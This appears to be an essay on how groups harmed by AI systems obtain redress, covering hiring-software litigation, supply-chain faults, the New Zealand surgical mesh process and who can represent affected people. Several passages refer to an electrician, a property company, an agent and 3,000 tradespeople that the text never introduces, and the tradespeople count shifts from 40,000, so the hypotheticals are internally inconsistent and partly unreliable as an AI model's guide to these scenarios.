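Suppose an online directory uses an AI system to rank tradespeople, and a fault pushes 40,000 of them down the list. Each loses about $30 of work over a year, for a total of $1.2 million. Hardly anyone would fill in a form or attend a meeting to recover $30, so if the directory waits for complaints, it will pay almost nothing. It could instead credit every account automatically, or spend the money on something the tradespeople share, such as regular outside checks of the ranking. Forty thousand people can't negotiate that choice with the directory, so someone has to represent them.

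The tradespeople might at least notice that work is slow, but a job applicant rejected by screening software usually can't tell whether the rejection was faulty. According to Hopkins and colleagues, someone must recognize a harm before there can be any redress, though it need not be the responsible party.

An audit can show that people were harmed without showing which people. Say 10,000 people over 50 applied for jobs through a faulty tool, and an auditor estimates from the rejection rates that it wrongly denied about 200 of them an interview, but can't tell which 200. If a lost interview is worth $2,000, the company owes $400,000. Split equally among all the applicants, that is $40 each, which is far too little for the 200 and a windfall for everyone else. Where the jobs are still open, reviewing all 10,000 applications again would be better amends, because the interviews would go to the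 people who should have had them.

People can't accept amends for a harm they haven't heard of. The company holds the list of applicants, so it may be the only one able to tell them, but anyone it tells could then make a claim against it. A regulator should therefore be able to order the company to notify people before anyone complains.

### When several companies share the responsibility

Job applicants have sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports Workday's argument that it only supplied software and that the employers made the hiring decisions. The court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. An applicant who had accepted Workday's argument would have had to pursue each employer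 separately.

Hopkins and colleagues study AI supply chains, the networks of outsourced models, data and tools behind many AI products. They argue that redress in such a chain is possible only if the necessary parties agree to the remedy, or someone can compel them, and the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible. These conditions apply separately to recourse, repair, reparation and prevention, so a company may be able to compensate someone for a fault that it can't correct.

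The main example is a hypothetical hospital. One company's software transcribes doctors' speech into patient records, and another company's model uses the records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that works better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms when they are spoken with certain accents. The sepsis model then underestimates the danger to some patients, and doctors respond too slowly. The sepsis model's developer may not know that the transcription company exists.

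The hospital can stop the harm by switching off the sepsis model. Replacing it with a competitor's may not help, because the new model could be using the same faulty records. The transcription company has to help fix the fault, but it has commercial reasons not to investigate thoroughly. Before victims can be compensated, someone has to trace the fault to a company. Preventing further harm might require testing each update with all the connected products, and companies that may never have dealt with one another would have to cooperate to do that.

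Redress also depends on who owns the software. A single firm that owned all of it could find the fault more easily, but it would control the evidence and have little reason to admit anything. Small competing firms would try harder to keep the hospital as a customer, but they might never find the cause, and any refunds they offered would go to the hospital rather than to a patient with untreated sepsis. The analysis is conceptual, with no interviews or fieldwork, so it shows where redress can fail but not how often.

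The electrician could face the same problem. Suppose the false conviction came from the developer's model, which sometimes adds it to its answers when anyone asks about her by name. She makes four demands, and the property company accepts them all.

| Her demand | Kind of redress | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Take down the profile | Recourse | The property company |
| Write to the two clients | Repair | The property company |
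| Pay $1,200 for the canceled jobs | Reparation | The property company |
| Stop the model from calling her a fraud | Prevention | Only the developer |

The property company can't do what it has agreed to do. The developer has no contract with the electrician, and the property company may be one of thousands of customers. Retraining a model for one person is expensive and might not work. The developer could block all answers about the electrician's name, but that would also block answers about everyone who shares it. Making the model check a reliable source before it mentions any conviction would protect far more people, but it would make the model somewhat slower and more expensive.

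The property company should tell her which promise depends on the developer, send the developer the logs, and stop using the model for profiles until the fault is fixed. Developers should have a fixed deadline for answering requests that deployers pass on. She should be able to collect all her compensation from the property company and leave the two companies to settle who bears the cost. The EU's revised product liability rules allow this for the kinds of damage they cover. Compensation won't correct the model, so a court or regulator also needs power over the developer.

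### The New Zealand process for people injured by surgical mesh

In 2019, New Zealand's Ministry of Health tried a restorative process for people injured by surgical mesh, which surgeons implant to support weakened tissue. The case is relevant here because there were hundreds of injured people and they blamed many organizations, although they were patients rather than third parties and the harm didn't involve AI.

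The ministry designed the process with Mesh Down Under, a campaign group for injured patients, and restorative justice specialists at Victoria University of Wellington. Wailling, Marshall and Wilkinson (2019), in *Hearing and Responding to the Stories of Survivors of Surgical Mesh*, report that more than 600 people told their stories between July and October. Some spoke at one of 32 "listening circles", where officials heard them without interrupting. Others had a private meeting or entered their stories in an online database. The organizers warned participants that the circles would not resolve their individual cases.

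The researchers drew a list of needs from the stories and grouped them under six headings, including surgeons' qualifications, specialist mesh services and informed consent. In November, health agencies and professional bodies met for a day to decide what they would do about each. Mesh Down Under's leaders attended on behalf of the injured. Participants agreed on 19 actions, including planning specialist centers and setting national standards for surgeons, though some actions still needed approval within the organizations. ACC, the state accident insurer, would also work with patients' representatives on a way to review mesh claims it had declined, but it warned that the outcomes might not change.

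The ministry convened the process, took on coordinating the work, and led the "round table" that would oversee it and check whether it was done. An AI company with all three roles would obviously be open to the accusation that it controlled its own oversight.

Participants had said that a meaningful apology must include compensation, but none of the 19 actions guaranteed any. People had also named the manufacturers among the responsible parties in an earlier survey, but no manufacturer is on the list of organizations invited to the November meeting. The Newcastle Herald's *Australian pelvic mesh injured women back Kiwi sisters fighting for compensation* reports that New Zealand's no-fault scheme also blocks legal claims against manufacturers. A process for AI harm could go wrong in the same way if the deployers made promises but the developer did not take part.

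Mesh Down Under had told the meeting that its members wanted a formal government apology to come last, after a commitment to repair. The group had helped design the process, but on the day the results came out it issued a statement, *Surgical Mesh Restorative Justice Report Finally Released* (2019), asking where the "tangible concrete commitments" were.

In *Healing after harm* (2020), Wailling, Wilkinson and Marshall evaluated the process the following year. By their count, 585 injured people and relatives had taken part, of whom 423 had agreed to further contact and 215 answered the survey. Most had felt heard and supported, but the median answer was "neither agree nor disagree" on whether they had come away more confident that their own needs would be met. Many didn't know about any progress on the 19 actions, or that the round table was responsible for them. They wanted an independent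 advocate on the round table because the existing patient representatives had too little power.

The pandemic had delayed the work, and ACC apologized only after the survey closed. The evaluators had run the process themselves, and the ministry had commissioned their study, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise. The Ministry of Health's project update, *Hearing and Responding to the Stories of Survivors of Surgical Mesh* (2021), described work on the actions as continuing two years after the meeting.

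### What groups have obtained from AI companies and agencies

Most people harmed by AI are never invited like that and have to force a response. Pi and colleagues examined 43 cases in which people made specific demands of an organization that built, used or governed an AI system. They collected 87 candidates from the AI Incident Database, earlier studies and the news, and stopped adding cases when further ones showed nothing new. Three researchers then coded who had complained, how the organization responded and what resulted.

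Their case table lists compensation or restitution in only seven of the 43 cases. In 21, the organization withdrew the system or made a technical repair, and 15 led to wider changes in policy or practice. Sixteen were still at least partly unresolved, and six produced little or nothing. A case can fall into several categories. The counts suggest that groups get a system changed more often than they get compensated. Character.AI, for example, restricted minors' chats before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. The researchers chose well-documented disputes, so the counts don't measure anyone's chances of success.

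Pi and colleagues also found that public pressure couldn't make up for weak enforcement. European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI repeatedly, but it largely avoided paying by arguing that they had no jurisdiction over it.

Whoever speaks for a harmed group may need to keep going for more than a decade, even if the group wins. In 2012, people on Medicaid in Idaho sued over a formula that the state used to set their care budgets and called a trade secret. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula. In March 2025, a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise it. The work was still unfinished in 2026.

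### Who can speak for the group

| Representative | Who authorized them | What members who disagree can do | Whether they can accept amends for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | Voters, most of whom weren't harmed | Lobby, or vote for someone else | No, though they can pass laws that change what people may claim |
| Advocacy organization | Its founders and members | Leave, or object in public | Only for people who have expressly agreed |
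| Class representative in court | A judge, usually after a few people volunteer | Object, and in most American damages cases opt out | Can give up legal claims if the judge approves, but can't forgive |
| Randomly chosen panel | Whoever convenes it | Publish a dissent if on the panel, or write to it if not | No, it can only recommend |

Elected officials can protect people who don't know they are at risk. In 2019, San Francisco's supervisors banned city agencies from using facial recognition, although voters loosened the city's controls on surveillance in 2024. But officials may not be free to tell the public what they know. In Peculiar, Missouri, a company required confidentiality agreements that stopped elected representatives from giving residents the details of a planned data center.

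Advocacy groups are more persistent. Mesh Down Under, for example, had been lobbying governments since 2012. But these groups represent the people who find them, and the job applicant who never learned of the faulty software won't look for one.

Class representatives have the most legal power. Authors sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books to train its models, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors kept any claims over what the models produce in the future. The few authors who sued couldn't have consulted everyone with rights in the roughly 500,000 works, so a judge had to review the terms on the others' behalf.

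In a class action of this kind, people who do nothing normally lose their claims. It would be wrong for the property company to treat the electrician's silence as giving up a claim. The class action rule is easier to defend when a judge has examined the terms, people have had proper notice, and most of them would otherwise get nothing. In the age discrimination claims against Workday, by contrast, applicants have to opt in. That protects people who disagree, but it leaves out anyone who never hears about the case.

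A panel chosen by lot would include people who would never have complained. Suppose one in five of the 3,000 tradespeople would prefer a visible correction to a deleted profile. A panel of 12 would have about a 7% chance of including none of them, and a panel of 50 would have almost no chance. The company could also draw a panel from the 10,000 job applicants without knowing which 200 lost an interview. Ireland has used such panels to advise on constitutional questions, but this is only indirect evidence that they would work well for judging amends.

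A sensible arrangement would use several of these representatives. A panel could choose the form of the amends, a judge or ombudsman could approve the amounts, and an advocacy group with its own funding could check delivery.

### Members who refuse

If only the person wronged can release the wrongdoer, then the other 2,999 tradespeople can't release the property company from what it owes the electrician. This objection is correct about acceptance.

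But some remedies, such as having the agent check identities before it publishes, must be the same for all 3,000 people. The group can fairly decide on these together, as neighbors might vote on how to repair a shared roof. People who are outvoted get the same remedy as everyone else, but the vote doesn't mean they have forgiven the agent.

Money can be divided, so each person should be free to refuse her share. Suppose an ombudsman approves a payment of $3,000 to each of 3,000 tradespeople, and 2,850 accept. The company pays them, and the other 150 can take their claims to court. The company may then say that 2,850 people accepted its offer, but not that the tradespeople as a group did.

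The company will object that it is paying partly to end the matter. Some American settlements therefore let the defendant withdraw if too many people opt out. That puts pressure on anyone who refuses, because her refusal could cost the others their money. It would be fairer for the company to pay those who accept and keep the same sum per person in reserve for those who don't. The company's risk would be limited, since anyone who refuses would still have to prove her claim.

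The decision is harder when a company can't pay everyone, because a larger award to one person leaves less for the rest. Bankruptcy courts already impose a single plan on creditors who voted against it, and a court could reasonably do the same here. The electrician would then lose her right to collect more, but the company still couldn't claim that she had accepted its amends.
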